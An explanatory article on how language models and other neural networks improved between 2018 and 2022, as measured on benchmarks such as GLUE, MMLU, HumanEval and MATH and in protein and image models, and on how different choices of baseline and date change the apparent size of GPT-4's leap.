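# Neural network capability gains from 2018 to 2022 compared with the leap to GPT-4

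## What exactly is being compared?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and reported that it considerably outperformed existing language models. The field had already changed a good deal over the previous five years. In 2018, researchers adapted a language model to one task at a time. By the end of 2022, anyone with a web browser could ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for an essay or a short program. How much GPT-4 added to that depends on which two points are compared, and people who disagree over the answer have often picked different ones.

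### The basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. Nobody writes the rules for turning an input into an output. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. The language models that matter here all use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

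Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer trains the network on a mass of ordinary text to predict parts of it from other parts. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answers are already in it. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) used more than 7,000 unpublished books to train the model now known as GPT-1 to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For Google's BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides.

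Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task or kind of behaviour. Radford and colleagues did this separately for each task, producing a specialised model each time. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they used labelled sentence pairs, about 550,000 of them in the largest set. The term also covers part of how ChatGPT was made, which looks rather different. OpenAI (2022) had people write sample conversations and rank alternative answers, then adjusted the model towards the kind of answer that people ranked highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), mostly shapes how a model responds to a request.

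Few-shot prompting involves no training. The user puts a few solved examples into the input, such as three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, and the model continues the pattern. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as its input could hold. They reported that fine-tuning usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands. A fine-tuned specialist and a general model with a few-shot prompt can therefore get the same score after seeing very different numbers of examples, which matters when deciding which model held the record before GPT-4.

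Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It roughly doubles if either the number of parameters or the amount of training text doubles while the other stays the same.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If the top three models score 97, 98 and 98 out of 100, and some of the missing points come from mistakes in the answer key, the next model cannot show a large gain, however good it is.

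### The models

| Model | Developer | First made public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | about 110 million |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 110 million and 340 million (two versions) |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 14 February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion |
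| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 2022, under another name | not published |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | not published |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | not published |

"First made public" means different things in different rows. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model for fear of misuse, and for months outsiders could download only smaller versions. DeepMind (Google's sister company) and Google published papers on Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM without opening the models to the public at the time. The date for GPT-4 is the day OpenAI announced it, and Willison (2023) quoted the announcement on his blog that same day.

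GPT-3.5 is the hardest model to assign a date to. Developers could use a model in this family from March 2022, but its product name didn't distinguish it from GPT-3 models. When ChatGPT appeared, AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5 and that the name referred to a series of models. A score reported only for "GPT-3.5" therefore doesn't identify which model was tested.

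The parameter column is of limited use in this comparison. Parameter count was a handy proxy for progress through GPT-3, rising more than tenfold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and more than a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Size had also started to become a misleading proxy by then. DeepMind built Chinchilla after Gopher and trained it on much more text, and it was the better model with a quarter of the parameters.

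### Which baseline?

The baseline is the earlier model or system against which a gain is measured. GPT-4's name suggests GPT-3 as its baseline. The two were released nearly three years apart, so measuring from GPT-3 counts everything OpenAI worked out in between as part of GPT-4's gain, including any improvements users had already seen in ChatGPT.

OpenAI mostly measured GPT-4 against GPT-3.5. The exam results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* have columns for GPT-4, GPT-4 without image input and GPT-3.5. GPT-3 has no column there or in the report's main comparison on academic benchmarks. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is probably the one most people noticed, since they had spent the winter using ChatGPT. But OpenAI explained in its announcement of GPT-4 that it had rebuilt its whole training system over two years and had trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of it. Some of the gains from that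 rebuilding are presumably already in GPT-3.5, so a comparison that starts there leaves them out.

The remaining option is the best system from any developer. This suits a question about frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, because a company can greatly improve on its own last model and do little more than catch up with a rival. DeepMind and Google also made progress between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so part of the gap between the two OpenAI models may consist of gains that other developers had already made.

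"The best system" can also mean two things. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best outside language model using few-shot prompting in one column, and with the best outside system of any kind, including those tuned for the particular benchmark, in another. The second column covers seven benchmarks, each with a different record holder. No single system matched all seven records, so beating the whole column is a harder test than beating any one competitor, and a slightly artificial one. On the programming benchmark, the record holder combines OpenAI's own GPT-3.5 with another team's method.

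### Which date?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document appended to the technical report, says that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", seven months before its release. GPT-4 therefore falls after the 2018 to 2022 period if models are dated by release, but within it if they are dated by the end of training. OpenAI had already been testing GPT-4 for about three months when it launched ChatGPT, which was built on GPT-3.5.

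"Finished training" very likely refers to pretraining, though the phrase is ambiguous. Robert_AIZI (2023), in *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong the day after the release, wondered why OpenAI had not written "pre-training" if that was what it meant. The *System Card* distinguishes an early version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, from the launch version, fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless, and it describes continual improvement of the model since August. Some of that later work used data from ChatGPT. The announcement describes six months spent aligning the model, which means bringing its behaviour into line with what its makers wanted. The exact model that people used in March 2023 therefore did not exist in August 2022.

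Whether GPT-4 is dated to August 2022 or March 2023 matters only for some abilities. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, OpenAI found that the pretrained base model and the model after RLHF did equally well on average, so August 2022 is a fair date for exam knowledge. On a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, it found the base model only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but the model after RLHF much better, so that improvement came between August and March.

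The choice of date also affects which systems GPT-4 should be compared with. OpenAI's comparison includes Flan-PaLM, a fine-tuned PaLM that Google published in October 2022, and LLaMA, which Meta published in February 2023. Dating GPT-4 to August 2022, when its training ended, would arguably mean dropping both, since neither was public yet. GPT-4's lead over the remaining systems could then only stay the same or grow. But the other models should then be dated by training too, because comparing GPT-4's training date with other developers' publication dates favors GPT-4. Developers often don't say when a training run ended.

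### A step or a rate?

Robert_AIZI concluded from the release that progress in capabilities was "continuing without slowing". A commenter, hold_my_fish, replied that it had slowed. GPT-2 came out in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, so the second gap was three times as long as the first, and at a constant pace the second improvement should have been about three times as large. To the commenter, the two improvements seemed similar in size, or the second smaller, which would mean progress had run at about a third of its earlier speed.

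The arithmetic slightly overstates the slowdown because it counts in calendar years. The gaps are about 15 months (February 2019 to May 2020) and 34 months (May 2020 to March 2023), so if the two steps were equal, the later pace was a bit under half the earlier one. That would still be a slowdown, but the commenter offered only an impression that the steps were equal.

Robert_AIZI suggested replacing the original wording with "continuing without hitting a wall", because dividing a change in some metric by a change in time gives a result that depends heavily on the metric. He also admitted that he had based the claim on his own shrinking estimate of the number of years left before human-level AI. The commenter accepted the new wording. Earlier in the thread, when another reader asked how to measure progress more objectively, the same commenter had granted that a person who cared mainly about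 the bar exam, where GPT-4 placed far above GPT-3.5, would be justified in seeing an acceleration. The period of fastest progress can differ between two metrics even if both rank every model in the same order.

The disagreement can persist even if everyone accepts a single scale. For example, three hypothetical models, A, B and C, score 20, 40 and 70 on a 100-point benchmark. Their developer releases A in January 2019 and B in January 2020, each as soon as its training ends. C finishes training in April 2021, but the developer tests it for nine months and releases it in January 2022. In a variation of this example, the developer also releases an interim model, B-plus, in July 2021, with a score of 60.

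| Comparison | Gain in points | Time | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 | 12 months | 20 |
| B to C, by release date | 30 | 24 months | 15 |
| B to C, by end of training | 30 | 15 months | 24 |
| B-plus to C, by release date | 10 | 6 months | 20 |

Four comparisons using the same score for model C give different results. Measured from B, C is the largest gain so far, at 30 points compared with 20. Per year between releases, progress is slower, at 15 points compared with 20. Per year between the ends of training, it is faster. Measured from B-plus, C is the smallest gain in the series, and the pace is exactly the same as before.

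The actual dates leave about as much room for interpretation. GPT-4 came three and a half months after GPT-3.5 counting from ChatGPT's release, or a year counting from the first GPT-3.5 model available to developers. The two models finished training roughly half a year apart, based on OpenAI's statement that the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished in early 2022. Depending on the dates used, the same gain in capability gives yearly rates that differ by a factor of more than three.

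## How far did language models come between 2018 and the end of 2022?

No single benchmark covers these five years. By mid-2020 the best models had little room left to improve their scores on the tests of 2018, and models from the BERT generation do barely better than guessing on the main tests of 2022. Measuring progress over the whole period therefore requires combining results from seven benchmarks that only partly overlap. Researchers also changed how they ran the tests, which accounts for a good deal of some of the largest gains.

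### Language understanding

GLUE was the standard test when GPT-1 and BERT came out. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine English tasks into one score. In one task the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a line from a film review is positive or negative. Most of the others involve pairs, such as judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. In one tricky example from a small diagnostic set, which the team scored separately, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't hold because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The overall score is a plain average of the nine task scores, so a task with 146 test items counts as much as one with 391,000.

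Scores on the GLUE benchmark rose quickly. A strong early system whose pretraining covered only single words scored 63.7. GPT-1 reached 72.8, and Devlin and colleagues reported 80.5 for BERT a few months later. Non-expert people score about 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the top entry stood at 88.4 by early July 2019. The field had closed the 14-point gap between GPT-1 and humans in about a year.

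"Human level" is a generous description of the result, because the leading system beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. It won those four by enough to put its average ahead. GLUE had no room left to measure progress well before models had learned everything it was supposed to test. On the diagnostic pairs, the best models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, on a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect.

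Something similar happened with SQuAD, a reading test with about 100,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a stretch of words in the paragraph, and the usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. People score 91.2. Another team's system had already passed that with 91.7 before a single BERT model scored 91.8 and a combination of seven scored 93.2. A second version, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, and the model has to recognise them. BERT scored only 83.1 on this version, against 89.5 for people, so part of its success on the original evidently came from being able to assume that the paragraph contained an answer. By May 2020, however, the record on SQuAD 2.0 had risen to 93.0.

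Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE in 2019 to replace GLUE. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six that most college-educated English speakers can do but the models of the time could not. In one task, a model reads the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. In another, it decides whether "board" has the same sense in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. Always giving the most common answer scores 47.1 points overall. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, and paid crowd workers scored 89.8. Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close, but a year later the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

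Size explains only part of BERT's lead over GPT-1. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT-1, and it still scored about four and a half points higher on a GLUE average that leaves out one faulty task. To find out why, they used BERT's training text to train a version that could use only the words to the left of each position, as GPT-1 does. It scored about ten points lower on SQuAD than an otherwise identical model that could use the words on both sides. The evidence in 2018 made predicting text from left to right look like the weaker design.

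### From a model per task to a prompt per task

BERT's results, like GPT-1's, come from separate copies of the model, each fine-tuned for a different task. Fine-tuning each copy took at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips, so the labelled examples cost more than the computing at this stage.

GPT-3 used a single model, prompted for each task, in place of specialised models. Brown and colleagues gave it 32 examples of each SuperGLUE task, and it scored 71.8. BERT had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 labelled examples. GPT-3 passed that score with fewer than eight examples per task.

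GPT-3 was still 17 points behind the best specialised system, however, and its results were very uneven. It got 92% of the cause-and-effect questions right but scored 49.4% on the word-sense task, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt didn't help. Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the tasks it did badly on involved comparing two sentences. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 69.8, slightly above the best result in the paper that introduced the dataset and 23 points below the record. It kept up with fine-tuned models on some tests, such as a trivia test on which it matched or beat those that also had to answer from memory.

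A chart of record scores would therefore show little change in May 2020, when probably the most important advance of the period took place. Without modification, GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, add three-digit numbers and unscramble words, depending only on what the user typed. The left-to-right design that had scored lower than BERT made this possible. A model that predicts the next token can continue any prompt, whereas BERT only fills gaps in existing text.

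### Knowledge

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, took the quick exhaustion of GLUE and SuperGLUE as a sign that such tests were missing something. Pretraining exposes a model to encyclopedias, textbooks and legal websites, and none of the language tests checked what it had picked up there. The questions in their benchmark, MMLU, come mostly from practice exams and university courses. One in professional law concerns an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a "no salesmen" sign and is injured by explosives buried in the driveway: can he recover damages? One in high school mathematics invents three units, says that 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and asks how many daps make 42 baps. (The answer is 40.)

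Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where an exam published it and an educated guess elsewhere. The human score on SuperGLUE happens to be the same, but it came from ordinary people rather than a hypothetical panel of 57 specialists.

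RoBERTa, a 2019 descendant of BERT, scored 27.9% even after fine-tuning on other question sets. With few-shot prompting, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26.0% and the full model scored 43.9%. The full model's best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%. It did badly in subjects that require calculation. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 the start of a mnemonic for the order of operations, it completed the mnemonic correctly but then evaluated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Its confidence also differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

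Accounts of progress on MMLU usually start from GPT-3's 43.9%, but the best score in the MMLU paper was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a range of question-answering datasets. Measured from that score, the rise to the end of 2022 is about five points smaller.

Most of the later rise came from general models. On the science and mathematics subjects, GPT-3 scored 36.7%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) lists 54.9% for Chinchilla and 58.7% for PaLM on the same subjects. Chinchilla scored 18 points higher than GPT-3 despite being much smaller, another case where parameter count is a poor guide to performance. The best result on the full benchmark before GPT-4 was Flan-PaLM's 75.2%, according to OpenAI's own comparison. Google made Flan-PaLM by fine-tuning PaLM on a large collection of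 tasks written as instructions, then tested it with five examples in the prompt.

### Following instructions

Fine-tuning had come back, now as a way to make a general model respond better to requests of all kinds. This was needed because a model trained on web text has learned to continue documents. If a user types a question, a plausible continuation could be an answer or more questions, as in a homework sheet.

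*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's solution. OpenAI applied RLHF, the procedure it later used for ChatGPT, to GPT-3, using prompts from users of its API, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They differ from GPT-3 only in the fine-tuning on human data. Human judges found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's and found that they followed explicit constraints in the request more reliably.

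Benchmarks from this period measure that improvement poorly. On MMLU, for instance, researchers usually just check which of the letters A to D the model rates as the most probable continuation, which requires no cooperative behaviour. A person who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT at the end of 2022 would have noticed an enormous difference, much of which does not appear in benchmark scores.

### Code

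In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the 164 Python problems of HumanEval by hand so that models couldn't have copied the solutions from public code. The model is given a function's name and a description of what it should do, and has to write the function's code. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero. Some problems are comparable to easy programming interview questions.

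The researchers run each program against about eight tests on average and count it as correct only if it passes them all. Earlier work had often compared the text of a program with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues showed that this can be a poor measure of correctness, since wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

GPT-3 solved 0% of the HumanEval programming problems. Codex, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters that OpenAI fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, solved 28.8%. GPT-3's score understates its ability, since Chen and colleagues had earlier seen it write simple programs. The gain came largely from the change in training data, as GPT-3 had much less code to learn from. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%, and about 8% of its training text was code from GitHub. Surprisingly, starting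 from a pretrained GPT model helped Codex learn faster but gave no better final results than training from scratch.

All these figures allow one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of the problems. Chen and colleagues calculated this by generating 200 programs per problem and counting the number *c* that passed. The chance that a random selection of *k* out of *n* programs contains a correct one is

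$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If only one of 200 generated programs is correct, the chance of finding it is 0.5% when one is drawn at random and 50% when 100 are drawn. The hundred-attempt score thus rewards a model for being right very occasionally, and it assumes that there is some way to identify the correct program. A programmer with a full set of tests has one. For a programmer without tests, the nearest figure comes from a version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when tests were used to select from its attempts. Selecting the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token instead solved 44.5%.

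By 2022 OpenAI's code-davinci-002 could do about as well with one attempt. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists its HumanEval scores as 47.0% for one attempt and 92.1% for a hundred. Different papers report different HumanEval scores for the same model, according to the survey, so a gap of a few points between two models means little if their scores come from different papers.

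### Mathematics

Mathematics was the slowest area to improve until 2022, when it became the fastest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. The problems use simple ideas but take several steps to solve, and even the largest models did badly on them. The much harder MATH dataset, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from American school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. One level 4 algebra problem is to find where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 through the point (5, 10) crosses the y-axis (at −10). The best published result on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with extra mathematical training.

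In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. Three changes led to that score, and Lewkowycz and colleagues report enough intermediate results to separate the effects of two of them fairly well.

Minerva is a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and on web pages that contain formulas. Most ways of cleaning up web pages for training remove or mangle formulas, but Minerva's training data preserved them. PaLM scored 8.8% on the MATH benchmark, and Minerva scored 33.6%. A smaller Minerva, with about a ninth of the parameters, scored 27.6%, about three times the score of the full-sized PaLM.

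Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer by including worked solutions in the prompt, whose format the model imitates. The usual explanation for why this helps is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't work through a problem that needs eight steps in the single token of a bare answer. If it writes the steps down, each one becomes part of the input for the next. PaLM's and Minerva's scores on MATH both already include this technique, so comparing them doesn't show its effect. Minerva's scores on the science and mathematics part of MMLU hint at the effect. It scored 63.9% when it picked a letter directly and 75.0% when it wrote out its reasoning 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer, though some of the 11-point gain must come from the repetition.

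The last change was voting. Instead of taking one solution per problem, Lewkowycz and colleagues generated 64 and kept the most common final answer, which raised the MATH score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so a model that is right a third of the time can still choose the correct answer on most problems. Unlike the earlier method of Cobbe and colleagues, voting doesn't require training a second model to rank the candidate solutions. It also doesn't need an answer key, which makes it a fairer measure of usable ability than the hundred-attempt score on HumanEval. However, it requires 64 times as much computation per question.

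About 25 points of the gain from PaLM to the final Minerva figure came from better training text, and 17 came from voting. On GSM8K, most of the gain came from voting. PaLM scored 56.5%, the extra training added barely two points, and voting raised the score to 78.5%. PaLM had already reached 74.4% with voting, so Minerva beat the previous record by only about four points.

The jump on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3% is also less abrupt than it looks from the published records. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's newest public language model (davinci-002, probably an early member of the GPT-3.5 family), which had no published MATH score, and it got 19.1% without special preparation for mathematics. They also tried fine-tuning Minerva on MATH's own training problems, the standard approach to a benchmark in 2018, but it made no difference. The same fine-tuning did help PaLM, so Minerva had apparently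 already learned from its broader technical text whatever it could have learned from those problems.

| Benchmark (human score) | Year | Model | Score | Evaluation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (87.1, non-experts) | 2018 | GPT-1 | 72.8 | fine-tuned for each task |
| | 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | fine-tuned for each task |
| | 2019 | best entry in July | 88.4 | fine-tuned |
| SQuAD 1.1 (91.2) | 2018 | BERT | 93.2 | fine-tuned, seven models combined |
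| SQuAD 2.0 (89.5) | 2018 | BERT | 83.1 | fine-tuned |
| | 2020 | GPT-3 | 69.8 | few-shot prompting |
| SuperGLUE (89.8, crowd workers) | 2019 | BERT | 71.5 | fine-tuned, with extra related data |
| | 2020 | GPT-3 | 71.8 | few-shot prompting, 32 examples per task |
| | 2020 | best fine-tuned system | 89.0 | fine-tuned |
| MMLU (about 89.8%, experts, estimated) | 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | few-shot prompting, up to 5 examples |
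| | 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | fine-tuned on other question sets |
| | 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | fine-tuned on instructions, 5 examples |
| HumanEval | 2021 | GPT-3 | 0% | one attempt |
| | 2021 | Codex | 28.8% | fine-tuned on code, one attempt |
| | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | one attempt |
| GSM8K | 2022 | PaLM | 56.5% | chain-of-thought prompting, one answer |
| | 2022 | Minerva | 78.5% | chain-of-thought prompting, vote over 40 |
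| MATH | 2021 | GPT-2, extra mathematical training | 6.9% | fine-tuned |
| | 2022 | Minerva | 33.6% | chain-of-thought prompting, one answer |
| | 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | chain-of-thought prompting, vote over 64 |

The last column matters for any comparison with GPT-4, because a new model tested with one answer can look like a small improvement on an old record set by a vote over 64 answers, even when the model itself is far better. At the end of 2022, the language tests had no room left for improvement, the best MMLU score was about 15 points below the expert estimate, and HumanEval and MATH were roughly half solved. Later models used up most of the remaining room. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites 93% on MMLU for OpenAI's o3 and 99% on HumanEval for its o4-mini, both models from 2025.

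### What the best models still got wrong

Minerva was the strongest of these models at mathematics, but its developers openly reported its limits. They collected 272 undergraduate problems from MIT course materials, on subjects such as differential equations and special relativity, and Minerva solved 30.8% of them even with voting. It had no calculator, and its arithmetic was less reliable on longer numbers. It added ten-digit numbers correctly more than 80% of the time, but eighteen-digit numbers just over 20% of the time.

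Lewkowycz and colleagues also looked at how the models failed. They took 201 problems that the medium-sized Minerva solved and the smallest did not. The smallest model reasoned incorrectly in 82 of them, miscalculated in 70, and misunderstood the question in only 22. The medium-sized model made fewer mistakes, but mostly for the same two reasons. Understanding the question, the skill that GLUE and SQuAD were built to test, was no longer the main obstacle.

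A correct answer didn't guarantee correct reasoning. The team checked a sample of the medium-sized model's correct answers by hand and estimated that about 8% rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest problems. Automatic scoring couldn't catch these cases because it checks only the final answer.

How well Minerva compares with people at mathematics depends on which people are used for comparison. Lewkowycz and colleagues judged it well below human performance, but its largest version scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, above the previous year's national average of 57%. A student who scored 65% would usually have some idea which answers were doubtful, whereas Minerva wrote out its wrong solutions in the same form as its right ones.

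Chen and colleagues found that Codex had trouble when a description strung together many operations, and that it mixed up which operation applied to which variable. On one of their sample problems, adding 1 to every number in a list, it wrote working code in 90% of attempts. On another, it had to undo a simple scrambling of a text, in which an earlier function had rotated the letters in groups of three, and it succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts.

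ChatGPT, the last major release of 2022, made one of these weaknesses familiar to the public. OpenAI warned in its announcement that the model sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers, and that it might claim not to know an answer but respond correctly when the question was slightly rephrased.

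## What did neural networks learn to do outside language in those years?

Between 2018 and 2022, while language models were becoming general, other teams built neural networks that predicted the shapes of proteins, drew pictures, transcribed speech, entered programming contests and played complex games. These systems had different training data and often different designs, and none could do another's task. Each field also measures progress differently, so the gains can't be added together. In image generation, the usual measure matches human perception poorly.

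### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take years. By 2020, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), laboratories had determined the shapes of about 170,000 proteins, while databases held some 180 million protein sequences. Researchers had tried for fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence alone.

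Progress in predicting protein structures is unusually easy to check because of CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give each team the sequences of about 100 proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined or are still determining. Independent scientists later compare the predictions with the laboratory results. No team can have trained on the answers, because they have not been published.

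The main score is the global distance test (GDT). The scorers lay the predicted chain over the real one, count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and average the four percentages. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, and all of them within 4 and 8, the score is 85. A score of about 90 is informally considered equal to laboratory work, since the remaining differences are about as large as experimental errors.

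DeepMind's AlphaFold came first at CASP13 in 2018. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a later virology paper, describes a gain of more than 20% in accuracy on the hardest category, proteins with little resemblance to any known structure. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all proteins and 87.0 in the hardest category. The next best predictions in that category scored about 25 points lower, even though other teams could by then build on the method and code DeepMind had published after 2018. The runner-up's score is therefore a rough guide to what the 2018 approach could achieve.

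The median does not show the weaker results. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) reports that about two-thirds of the proteins scored above 90. It also notes that the contest covered single proteins, whereas much of a cell's machinery consists of several proteins joined together.

AlphaFold 2 was a completely new design. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that receives a protein's sequence together with related sequences, mostly from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the related sequences contain hints about which parts of the chain lie close together. Earlier networks passed these hints to their map of the protein only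 once. AlphaFold 2 has 48 successive blocks, each of which uses the sequences to update the map and the map to update its representation of the sequences. It also uses the geometric fact that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C can't be far apart.

Jumper and colleagues borrowed one part of the training from BERT: they hid some entries in the related sequences and trained the network to recover them. Training took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which DeepMind called a relatively modest amount of computing. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from building knowledge about proteins into the network and from decades of public laboratory data. Language models, by contrast, improved with a fairly plain design and much more computing.

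### Pictures

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) presented BigGAN, the best image generator of its day. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random numbers into images while a second is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. Users could choose any of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but couldn't describe a scene. By 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the freely available Stable Diffusion could all generate a picture from a sentence. One of Imagen's sample pictures, for example, shows a corgi living in a house made of sushi.

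Researchers usually measure image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). They run a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, an image classifier, and record the 2,048 numbers that it computes for each image just before its final answer. For each set they then calculate the mean *m* of these numbers and their covariance *C*, which describes how they vary together. With *w* marking the real images, the distance is

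$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. A generator can score badly because its images look wrong or because they are too much alike.

BigGAN cut the best FID on small ImageNet pictures from 18.65 to 7.4. Much of that gain came from scale, as Brock and colleagues used two to four times as many parameters as earlier work and eight times as many images per training step. On somewhat larger pictures, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an FID of 6.95 for a deeper version of BigGAN and 3.60 for its own latent diffusion model. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, is 0.87 for both models. Recall, roughly the share of the real variety that the generated images cover, rises from 0.28 to 0.48, so on this test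 the newer model's pictures were more varied but no more realistic.

The standard test for generating images from text is COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. The model generates images from the captions, and researchers compare them with the photographs.

| Model | Year | Trained on COCO? | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 2018 | yes | 35.49 |
| XMC-GAN | 2021 | yes | 9.33 |
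| DALL-E | 2021 | no | 17.89 |
| Latent diffusion | 2021 | no | 12.63 |
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | no | 10.39 |
| Imagen | 2022 | no | 7.27 |

DALL-E 2 has a worse score than XMC-GAN in the last column, but XMC-GAN had trained on COCO's own photographs. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on DALL-E 2, claims a record only among models that had not. GPT-3 was in much the same position in 2020, when it scored below models fine-tuned for particular tests but could be used for far more.

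The leading image generators of 2022 all use diffusion. During training, researchers add random noise to images and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the caption to guide each step. The systems differ in how they process the caption. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, a model trained on roughly 650 million images with captions. One network turns the caption into CLIP's numerical summary of a suitable image, and another generates an image to fit that summary.

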